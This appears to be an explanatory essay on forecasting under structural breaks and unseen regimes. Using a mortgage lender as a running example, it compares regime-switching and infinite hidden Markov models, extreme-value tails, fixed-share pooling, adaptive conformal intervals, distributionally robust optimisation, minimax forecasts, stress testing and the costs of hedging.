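Suppose the lender's records span four regimes, in which house prices grew by an average of 3, 4, 6 and 7 percent a year. A hierarchical prior treats these averages as four draws from one wider distribution, and the average of the next regime as a fifth draw. If the wider distribution is normal and the lender starts from a standard neutral prior about its mean and spread, the next regime has a 4.6 percent chance of average growth below zero. This estimate depends heavily on how much the past regimes differed from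 one another. It would drop to 0.3 percent if the lender ignored the uncertainty in estimating the mean and spread from only four regimes.

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2006) presents a forecasting method that allows for new regimes. The model divides a series into regimes, each with its own coefficients and noise level, and estimates the common distribution these parameters come from. For each future month, it calculates the probability that the current regime will have ended by then. If the regime continues, the forecast uses the current coefficients, and if it ends, the model draws new ones from the common distribution. The final forecast averages the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, so a new regime counts more at longer horizons.

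They tested the model on three-month US Treasury bill rates. The model detected six breaks between 1947 and 1997, and they used it to forecast each of the next 60 months. Its root mean squared error was 1.36 percentage points. Regressions that ignored breaks had errors of 2.00 to 2.06 points, whether they used all the data, only the last five years, or all the data with less weight on older months. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, about two thirds of outcomes lay in the outer tails of the forecasts from a version of the model that assumed no new breaks. None lay in the outer tails of the full model's forecasts.

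All 60 forecasts started from December 1997, so they amount to one test on one change in interest rates. The model may also have overestimated the chance of a new regime. With the paper's average estimates, its formula implies about a 50 percent chance of a new regime within five years, but the formula includes one break too many, as if the current regime had already ended once. Without that extra break, the chance would be about 27 percent.

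A larger test gave weaker results. *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compared eight models that allow for future breaks, including a version of Pesaran's, with simpler ones on 60 US series. A break model had the lowest squared error for 85 percent of the quarterly series one quarter ahead and 77 percent a year ahead. These shares are less impressive than they look, because more than half of the models compared were break models and most of the differences were under 5 percent. Pesaran's model should help most at longer horizons, but it was best for eight of the 39 quarterly series one quarter ahead and only three a year ahead.

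Simpler models had the best log loss for about 80 percent of the quarterly series and nearly all the monthly ones. The best model was often a regression fitted only to the last few years. Bauwens and colleagues attribute this at least partly to differences in how widely the models spread their probability. Reserving probability for breaks, or for any unseen state, worsens log loss when they don't occur. However, the average differences between models were not statistically significant on either measure.

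### A model that can add a regime

A regime-switching model with K states gives no probability to state K + 1. An infinite hidden Markov model removes this limit. In the basic scheme, after n past steps, a state that the process has visited m times has probability m/(n + a) of coming next, and a completely new state has probability

a/(n + a)

The analyst chooses *a* or estimates it from the data. If *a* is 1, the chance of a new state at the next step is 0.1 percent after 999 steps and 0.01 percent after 9,999, so the forecast probability of a new regime keeps falling during a long calm.

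With a = 1, the chance of at least one new state in the next m steps is m/(n + m). After thirty years in known states, the lender would put the chance of a new one in the next thirty years at 50 percent, close to what Laplace's rule gives. After sixty calm years, the chance over the next thirty would be 33 percent. Lowering the estimate this way is reasonable if the hazard is constant, but if households borrow more during the calm, the true risk rises while the estimate falls.

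Practical versions tend to make new states even rarer. In the model from *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026), n counts only moves from the current state, and the numerator is multiplied by the small share of weight still reserved for new states. "Sticky" versions, reviewed in *Infinite Structured Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2014), add weight to staying in the current state.

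The model also needs a prior for price growth in a new state. Suppose the lender expects average growth in a new state to be 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and yearly growth to vary around that average by 2 points. With a 1-in-31 chance of a new state, the chance that prices fall next year is about 1 percent. If prices then fall by 10 percent, the two-state model from earlier would label the year a boom. The infinite model would put nearly all its probability on a new state and would forecast a further fall of about 9 percent if that state continued. Both the 1 percent and the quick response come from the prior, since there were no earlier data on the new state.

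Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, use the 2007–08 crisis to argue for infinite-state models, because its causes differed from those of earlier market downturns and a model with only "bull" and "bear" states could not represent it. They also report an earlier finding that an ordinary model with many spare states performs about as well, provided its prior leaves some of them empty. An infinite-state model can create near-copies of a state it already has, so its number of states is not a reliable count of real regimes. Computing time also rises steeply as data accumulate.

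One bad measurement can look like a new regime. Yiu and colleagues simulated a series with three regimes and replaced 1 percent of the observations with extreme values. A standard infinite model created more than 30 false regimes. Their remedy gives less weight to extreme observations and lets the model change state only after a batch of several observations. This cut the root mean squared error from 101.7 to 46.1. Even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of about 35 because of the extreme values, so the remedy removed most of the avoidable error. The share of detected changes that were real rose from 55 to 96 percent, but the average delay in detecting a change rose from 0.2 observations to 3.4.

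The error on hourly electricity demand from 2017 to 2020 fell from 0.57 to 0.47. The new version switched regime in March 2020, when the pandemic began, while the standard version mostly stayed in one regime. The two versions performed almost equally on trading data for Microsoft shares, where regimes change quickly and the best batch size was one observation.

### Extending the tail past the largest observation

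Extreme-value theory estimates the probability of outcomes beyond the record from the largest outcomes in it. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow one formula, the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that an observation above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is fat and has no upper limit. At zero the formula becomes exponential, and if ξ is negative, the distribution ends at a maximum.

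For example, suppose a river rose above 4 metres in ten of the past 50 years but never above 5.5, and an engineer wants to know how often it will exceed 7 metres. If σ is 0.5 metres and ξ is 0.2, it will do so about once in 260 years. If ξ is zero, the figure is about once in 2,000 years. If ξ is −0.2, the river can't rise above 6.5 metres. With only ten floods, the standard error of ξ is about 0.3, which is too large to tell which case is right.

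This shape assumption lets the engineer get around Mossel and Ohannessian's result that no method can learn the probability of a new record for every distribution. But the assumption describes only the tail of the process that produced the ten floods. If runoff from new buildings upstream raises every flood by a metre, a flood above 7 metres becomes as likely as one above 6 metres was before, about once in 95 years. A burst dam would produce a flood unrelated to the fitted curve. An analyst can let σ or the threshold change with time or rainfall, but must then assume that this relationship will continue.

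The lender could apply the formula to its years of slowest price growth and get a nonzero chance that prices will fall. But once prices fall, repossessed houses come onto the market and push prices down further, and this process may have been absent from the slow years.

### Keeping every forecaster in the pool

A lender can also combine several forecasters, including pessimistic ones. The usual Bayesian method multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A pessimistic forecaster loses weight in every calm period. If its log loss is 0.1 nats per period higher than the others', its weight after 1,000 calm periods is around e⁻¹⁰⁰. If its log loss is then 2 nats per period lower in a crisis, it needs about 50 periods to regain most of the weight.

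Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share rule, from the 1990s, adds a step after each update, taking a small share s of every forecaster's weight and dividing it equally among the others. With ten forecasters and s at 0.3 percent, the pessimist's weight settles near 0.3 percent instead of vanishing, and the pessimist dominates the forecast within about three periods of the crisis.

The rule has a guarantee against the best sequence of forecasters that anyone could pick with hindsight. If that sequence switches k times in T periods among N forecasters, the rule's total log loss exceeds the sequence's by at most

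ln N + k ln(N − 1) + k ln(1/s) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − s))

The proof treats the rule as a Bayesian average over all possible sequences of forecasters. A sequence with k switches starts with weight (1/N)(s/(N − 1))ᵏ(1 − s)ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, so the average gives the data at least this weight times the probability the sequence gives them. The bound is minus the logarithm of the weight. For ten forecasters, 1,000 periods, three switches and s at 0.3 percent, it is about 29 nats, or 0.03 per period. The bound requires no assumption about how the data arise.

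But the guarantee depends on the forecasters in the pool. A weighted average can't give an outcome more probability than the highest forecast does. If all ten forecasters put the chance of falling prices at one in a million or less, so does the combination, and even the best sequence of forecasters in hindsight predicts the fall badly. If one forecaster puts the chance at 30 percent but has a weight of 0.3 percent, it raises the combined probability of the first fall only to about one in 1,000. The lender could raise s or keep a fixed minimum weight on that forecaster, but either change would increase its log loss in every calm year.

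### Intervals that widen after a miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the width of a prediction interval without estimating how likely a new regime is. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the width from past errors. For a 90 percent interval, it uses a width that about 90 percent of past errors would have fitted inside, which works if future errors resemble past ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the share of errors left outside vary over time. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ the rate used to set the interval at time t, then

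αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and the step γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a 10 percent target and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. Starting from 0.1, twelve misses in a row bring it to −0.008. Any value below zero calls for an interval that never misses, so the interval becomes unbounded. A run of misses like this is realistic after a location shift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) contrasts a rise in spread, which leaves some outcomes near the forecast, with an extreme shift in the mean, which can force a miss at every step.

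Gibbs and Candès proved that after T steps the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

for any sequence of outcomes whatever. In the example this is 91/T, so guaranteeing an average within one percentage point takes 9,100 steps. A lender that forecasts once a year would wait 9,100 years. Actual performance is usually much better than this worst case, as *SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, found in its own tests.

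The guarantee covers the average over time, not any particular interval, so it can hold even when every finite interval in a new regime misses. This happens if every new error is larger than all the old ones and the method keeps using the old errors to set the interval's width. After the twelve misses, αₜ rises by 0.001 a step, and the interval stays unbounded for nine steps. The next interval is finite and misses, which lowers αₜ to −0.008 again. The method therefore misses exactly one outcome in ten, the guaranteed rate. Adding new errors to the reference set breaks this cycle, but only after the new regime has produced enough of them.

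### Tests of adaptive intervals

Gibbs and Candès applied adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to daily stock volatility. Intervals without adaptation failed badly for some companies, including the mortgage firm Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed close to 90 percent. However, Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over two-year windows, which can hide poor coverage in the first month of a crisis.

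Later tests often average in the same way. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) simulated a series whose mean rose by one standard deviation of the noise. Over the next 300 observations, fixed intervals covered about 84 percent of outcomes, and they report that ACI covered about 90 percent with every step size they tried. The update rule makes that result hard to explain for their smallest step, 0.001. Fixed intervals would miss about 48 of the 300 outcomes, 18 more than a 90 percent target allows, and 18 extra misses would lower αₜ only from 0.1 to 0.082, which would barely widen the interval.

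*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that existing versions of adaptive conformal inference covered 91 to 96 percent of outcomes overall, above the 90 percent target. But their coverage over a moving window strayed from the target after the shift. The paper's method, which adjusts past results, stayed close to it.

*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) measures two kinds of accuracy separately. An auditor needs the miss rate over a finished period to be close to 10 percent, while someone about to make a decision needs the next interval to have close to a 90 percent chance of covering the outcome. In simulations where the mean shifted by two standard deviations, the average miss rate of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) kept approaching the target, but the next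 interval's chance of covering the outcome was still off by about 8 percentage points after 5,000 forecasts, because every miss or success moves the interval again.

If the forecaster knows the date of the break, discarding all earlier errors and starting again improves the next interval. After a simulated shift of five standard deviations, this method's coverage at the 50th forecast was off by 3.5 points, compared with 8.1 for ACI and 5.2 for its best variant, which averages several copies with different steps. Li proves that the typical gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of new observations, and that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Knowing the date doesn't help with the first outcome, because the restarted method has no errors from the new regime to learn from and so begins with an unbounded interval.

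Restarting is also wasteful when little has changed. In simulations without a break, the restarted method's coverage was off by 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for one of the ACI variants. Li also forecast daily changes in bond yields, restarting the method after each of 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. Ten days after a decision, its coverage was off by an average of 12.8 points, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 for ACI and its variants.

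Li examined nine real breaks whose dates were announced in advance, and only one was large enough for the test to detect a benefit from restarting ACI at that date. In October 2021, Australia's electricity market began settling trades every five minutes. A 90 percent interval fixed before the change covered only 51.5 percent of the next 400 days in New South Wales. The best interval any method had produced 50 days after the change would have covered only about 45 percent of the days that followed. Errors from the first 50 days were evidently a poor guide to errors in the later period, which included the 2022 energy crisis.

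## Decisions that hold up when the forecast is wrong

Someone who expects forecasts to fail, as they did in Australia's electricity market, can choose actions that will have tolerable results even when the forecast is wrong. If the mortgage lender never lends more than 70 percent of a house's value, it can recover most of its money after a 20 percent fall in prices, whether its model put the chance of that fall at 10 percent or zero.

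### Does every possible state have a probability?

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, argued in *The Black Swan* (2007) that past records are least informative about the rare events that matter most. He advised people to spend less effort estimating the probability of such events and more on limiting the damage. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue more broadly that for many important decisions nobody can list the possible outcomes, which a probability distribution requires.

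Bayesians reply that every decision implies a probability, even if no one states it. Suppose a fall in house prices would cost the lender about 20 percent of its loan book, and an insurer offers to cover that loss for 1 percent of the book a year. If the lender cares only about its average profit and refuses the offer, it is acting as if the yearly chance of a fall were below about 5 percent. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti also argued that someone whose betting odds violate the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

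Many people make choices that do not fit any single probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If they used a single probability for the second urn, they would have to give red and blue each a chance below one half, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to one. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory explains this by assuming that people consider several probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them.

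The Bayesian argument shows that the lender can't avoid taking a position on the insurance, but the probability implied by its decision may not be well founded, since refusing cover is no evidence that falls are rare. A Bayesian can reserve some probability for "something else", but can't calculate an expected loss without knowing how much that would cost. In practice, the lender may only need to judge whether the chance of a fall is above or below 5 percent, which is easier than estimating it.

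### The best worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation turns the worst-case rule into a calculation. The lender chooses a set 𝒫 of plausible distributions, finds the highest expected loss each action x could have under any of them, and takes the action for which that figure is lowest:

minₓ max_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[loss(x)]

The set usually contains every distribution within a given distance, called the radius, of the observed frequencies. With a radius of zero, the lender relies on its records alone. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that with a large enough Wasserstein radius, the set includes, for each state, a distribution that makes that state certain. The lender then plans for the worst state on its list.

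Whether the set can include an unobserved state depends on how the lender measures distance. Suppose house prices grew by 6 percent in 27 of the lender's thirty years and by 1 percent in the other three. The lender lost 0.5 percent of its book in the better years and 2 percent in the slow ones. A 10 percent fall in prices, which never occurred, would cost it 20 percent. Requiring larger deposits would lose it some business and change the three losses to 1, 2.2 and 8 percent.

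The most common choice of distance is the KL divergence of the alternative distribution from the data, which divides the alternative's probability for each state by that state's observed frequency. A fall has an observed frequency of zero, so the distance is infinite for any alternative that gives a fall some probability. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, list this among the method's shortcomings. A lender using this distance never considers a fall, however large the radius, and keeps its ordinary terms because larger deposits cost more in both observed states.

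Reversing the two distributions in the KL divergence has nearly the opposite effect. With thirty records and a radius of 0.1, the set then contains every distribution that makes the lender's records at least 5 percent as likely as the best-fitting distribution does. A fall can have a probability of up to 9.5 percent, the same upper limit we got earlier from thirty years without a fall. But as Gao and Kleywegt point out, the limit doesn't depend on how extreme the state is, so a 90 percent fall could also have a 9.5 percent chance.

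The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart states are. It multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 4.5 percent of the probability from 1 percent growth to a 10 percent fall, a change of 11 percentage points, gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.045 × 11, or about 0.5. Within that same limit, only 2.3 percent could move to a 21 percent fall.

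| Distributions considered | Chance of a fall in the worst case for ordinary terms | Worst expected loss, ordinary terms | Worst expected loss, larger deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records alone | 0 | 0.65% | 1.12% |
| KL, alternative to data, radius 0.1 | 0 | 0.89% | 1.31% |
| KL, data to alternative, radius 0.1 | 9.5% | 2.50% | 1.78% |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.5 | 4.5% | 1.47% | 1.38% |

With the Wasserstein distance, the lender switches to larger deposits once the radius exceeds about 0.42, which allows a 3.9 percent chance of a fall in prices. Choosing the radius therefore means choosing how likely a fall might be, much as the Bayesians argue. The lender also has to add the possibility of a fall and its cost to the example, because none of these distances supplies either.

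### How large should the set be?

Standard theory lets the radius shrink to zero as data accumulate, because it assumes that the next outcome comes from the same distribution as the old ones. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) instead assumes that each past distribution lies within a known distance of the next outcome's distribution, and that this distance grows with age, so older observations get less weight. If the distance grows by a fixed amount each period and the radius is three times that amount, only the last two observations count, with a weight of two thirds on the latest and one third on the one before. More data can't reduce the radius to zero, because if every past value was identical and the next distribution lies some distance away, the radius must be at least that distance for the set to include it.

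Modellers tend to choose the radius that would have led to the best decisions on past data. Over the lender's thirty years, larger deposits would have cost an extra 0.47 percent of the book a year for no benefit, so tuning on those years would favour a radius below 0.42 and leave the lender exposed to a fall.

A large radius can exaggerate the chance of rare events. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a power company decides how much generating capacity to add. The chance of extreme demand is 1 percent, but it rises to 8.5 percent in the worst case in a Wasserstein set. Under the example's costs, capacity built only for extreme demand pays for itself when that chance is above 4.4 percent, so the recommended addition rises from 0.5 to 1.5 units. The paper proposes adding a KL penalty to the distance, which lowers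 the worst-case chance to 4.8 percent, still enough to justify building slightly more.

In a simulated five-node grid, the penalty cut costs on ordinary held-out days by 8.5 percent. Expected unmet demand on extreme days barely changed, from 166 to 165 megawatt-hours a day. But Shen and colleagues also prove that their set, like the ordinary KL set, leaves out any scenario that isn't already in the data. The held-out days came from the same ten-year dataset, so the test can't measure how much that omission would matter in a new regime.

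### Minimax forecasts

The worst-case rule can also produce a forecast. *Robust Forecasting* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) studies a forecaster who knows only that an event's probability lies between a lower limit p_L and an upper limit p_U. The minimax forecast is the one with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Under log loss or squared error, this is the probability in the range that is closest to one half, because outcomes are hardest to predict there. If the yearly chance of falling house prices could be anything from zero to 9.5 percent, the minimax forecast is 9.5 percent.

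Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the expected loss beyond that of a forecaster who knows the true probability. Under squared error, the forecast with the smallest worst-case regret is the midpoint of the range, about 4.8 percent for the lender. Under log loss, it is the value d for which

ln(d/(1 − d)) = (h(p_L) − h(p_U)) / (p_U − p_L)

where h(p) is the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign, which would give the lender a forecast of 96 percent.) The result is 3.5 percent, close to the 3.1 percent from Laplace's rule.

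If the lender only has to decide whether to prepare for a fall, it should do so under the minimax rule when an unexpected fall costs at least 10.5 times as much as needless preparation. Under minimax regret, the threshold is about 20 times.

These forecasts are nearly useless when the range of possible probabilities is wide. Christensen and colleagues simulate a model of yes-or-no outcomes for many people over two periods. Several versions of the model fit the data equally well, no matter how many people the data cover, but for someone whose last outcome was "no", the probability of "yes" next time ranges from 30 to 68 percent across these versions. The minimax forecast for that person is 50 percent. To allow for a structural break, the forecaster widens the range by including distributions near the old one, and again has to decide how near they must be.

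### Stress tests

In a stress test, a bank assumes a particular bad scenario and calculates how much it would lose. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the scenario is, but the loss calculation can still be wrong, as it was in S&P's 2005 test of mortgage losses.

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from its own failure and works back to the mildest conditions that would cause it. If a 10 percent fall in prices costs the bank 20 percent of its book, and losses grow in proportion to the fall, then a 3 percent fall would exhaust reserves worth 6 percent of the book. The bank can then judge whether a 3 percent fall is plausible, which is easier than estimating the likelihood of every possible fall.

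Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue for similar tests of forecasting models in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, record heating demand, frozen power plants and failing sensors affected one another. The usual robustness tests add random noise to each value separately, which cannot reproduce such a chain of failures. Zhao and colleagues propose that every test specify its scenario, the operation that creates it and its severity, though someone still has to think of the scenario.

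### Manufacturing a storm that never happened

Hurricane Sandy turned sharply west in 2012 and struck the American East Coast, a path with no precedent in the records. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, looked for ways ordinary hurricanes could have done the same. They used a weather model that let them calculate how each small change in the starting conditions affects the later forecast. Over 1,000 rounds, they adjusted the weather before Hurricane Fiona of 2022 to lower the forecast pressure two days later near where Sandy came ashore, with a penalty for large adjustments.

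The altered Fiona turned west and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy. Four other hurricanes also became deeper than Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough in the jet stream, and much less from changes to the hurricane itself.

Physical models give some evidence that such a storm is possible, but they don't prove it. When Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting conditions through two finer versions of the model, the storm appeared in nearly the same place, at 927 and 929 hPa. The trough cooled to −22°C, slightly below the record lows for that date at two nearby weather stations (−20°C and −21°C). But the model was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and the researchers chose the size of the penalty themselves. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the storm is. None of 1,000 runs with random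 changes of similar size came close to the altered storm.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) also estimated probabilities in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They ran 400 parallel simulations of summer weather in a simplified physical climate model. At set times, an AI model forecast which runs were heading towards a heat wave, and the algorithm copied those runs and stopped many of the others. Copying would make heat waves look too common, so the method corrects for this by weighting the runs. If it splits one run into two, for example, each copy counts half as much.

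The combined method's results matched a reference set of 50,000 ordinary simulations, even for heat waves expected once in 50,000 years. With 400 ordinary simulations, estimates were accurate only for heat waves expected about once in 50 years or more often. The AI model alone gave wrong frequencies even for events expected once in a decade or so, which is consistent with FourCastNet's difficulty with storms stronger than those in its training data. In the combined method, the AI model only guides the search, and the physical model produces the heat waves.

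These frequencies are correct for the simulated climate, which Lancelin and colleagues kept stationary. They did not test how closely the simulated rare events match real ones. The lender has even less assurance for a generated housing crash, because no physical equations govern house prices. Past crashes in other countries are probably the lender's best evidence that a scenario is possible.

### What a hedge costs

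The insurance would cost the lender 1 percent of its book a year and pay the extra 19.5 percent it would lose in a fall. The lender breaks even on average if the yearly chance of a fall is 1/19.5, or 5.1 percent. At Laplace's estimate of 3.1 percent, the insurance is worth 0.61 percent of the book a year, but at the upper limit of 9.5 percent it is worth 1.85 percent.

If an uninsured fall would also bankrupt the lender and cost its owners a further 15 percent of the book, the break-even chance drops to 2.9 percent, and Laplace's estimate then justifies the insurance. The insurer must also survive the fall. AIG, which had sold protection on mortgage securities, needed a government rescue in 2008 because so many of its obligations came due together.

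Reserves avoid that dependence. Suppose the lender holds an extra 20 percent of its book in safe assets that earn two percentage points less than loans, which costs 0.4 percent of the book a year. The reserves prevent the bankruptcy, although they do not reduce the loss. They are worthwhile if the chance of a fall exceeds 0.4/15, or 2.7 percent.

The lender can also have its model pass unusual applications to a person instead of scoring them. This helps with unfamiliar borrowers, but after a fall in house prices, new applications may look much like the old ones. It also doesn't protect existing loans. A fixed limit on loan size, such as 70 percent of the house's value, protects loans after they are made, even if no one detects the change in the market. But the lender loses business from borrowers who can't raise a 30 percent deposit, most of whom would have repaid.

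### Is worst-case planning wasteful?

In machine learning, robust training has had mixed results even for rare groups that are present in the data. Across five datasets in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), an ordinary neural network averaged 72.1 overall and 44.7 on the group where it did worst. The best of three robust methods averaged 70.0 and 47.8, while another was worse than the ordinary network on both measures. One possible explanation, from *DORO* (2021), is that robust methods concentrate on the examples with the highest losses, many of which are outliers. Mislabeling 20 percent of the examples in one dataset barely affected ordinary training but greatly harmed two robust methods.

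Investors have a similar dispute about tail-risk funds, which typically buy options that pay out when share prices collapse. Universa, a fund manager that Taleb advises, reported a return of about 3,600 percent for March 2020, when the pandemic caused a crash. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, had ended its tail-hedging programme shortly before and, according to news reports, missed a payout estimated at more than $1 billion. CalPERS replied that such hedges were expensive and too hard to buy on the scale it needed. Cliff Asness, whose firm AQR sells competing strategies, argued that investors can usually protect themselves more cheaply by holding fewer shares.

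The 3,600 percent is the payout relative to the small sum at stake in the options, so it doesn't show how much a whole portfolio gained after years of premiums. But years of losses before a crash don't show that the hedge was bad. Even if the chance of a payout each year is 5.1 percent, the level at which the lender's insurance breaks even, there is a 21 percent chance that it pays nothing in thirty years. Buyers can also expect to lose money on average, because sellers charge extra for taking on the risk, as they do with fire insurance.

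The objection about waste is strongest for hedges against one specific disaster, because many feared disasters never happen and money spent on one can't be used for the others. Insurance against falling house prices would not help the lender if borrowers stopped paying for some other reason, while reserves would help even if nobody had thought of that reason.
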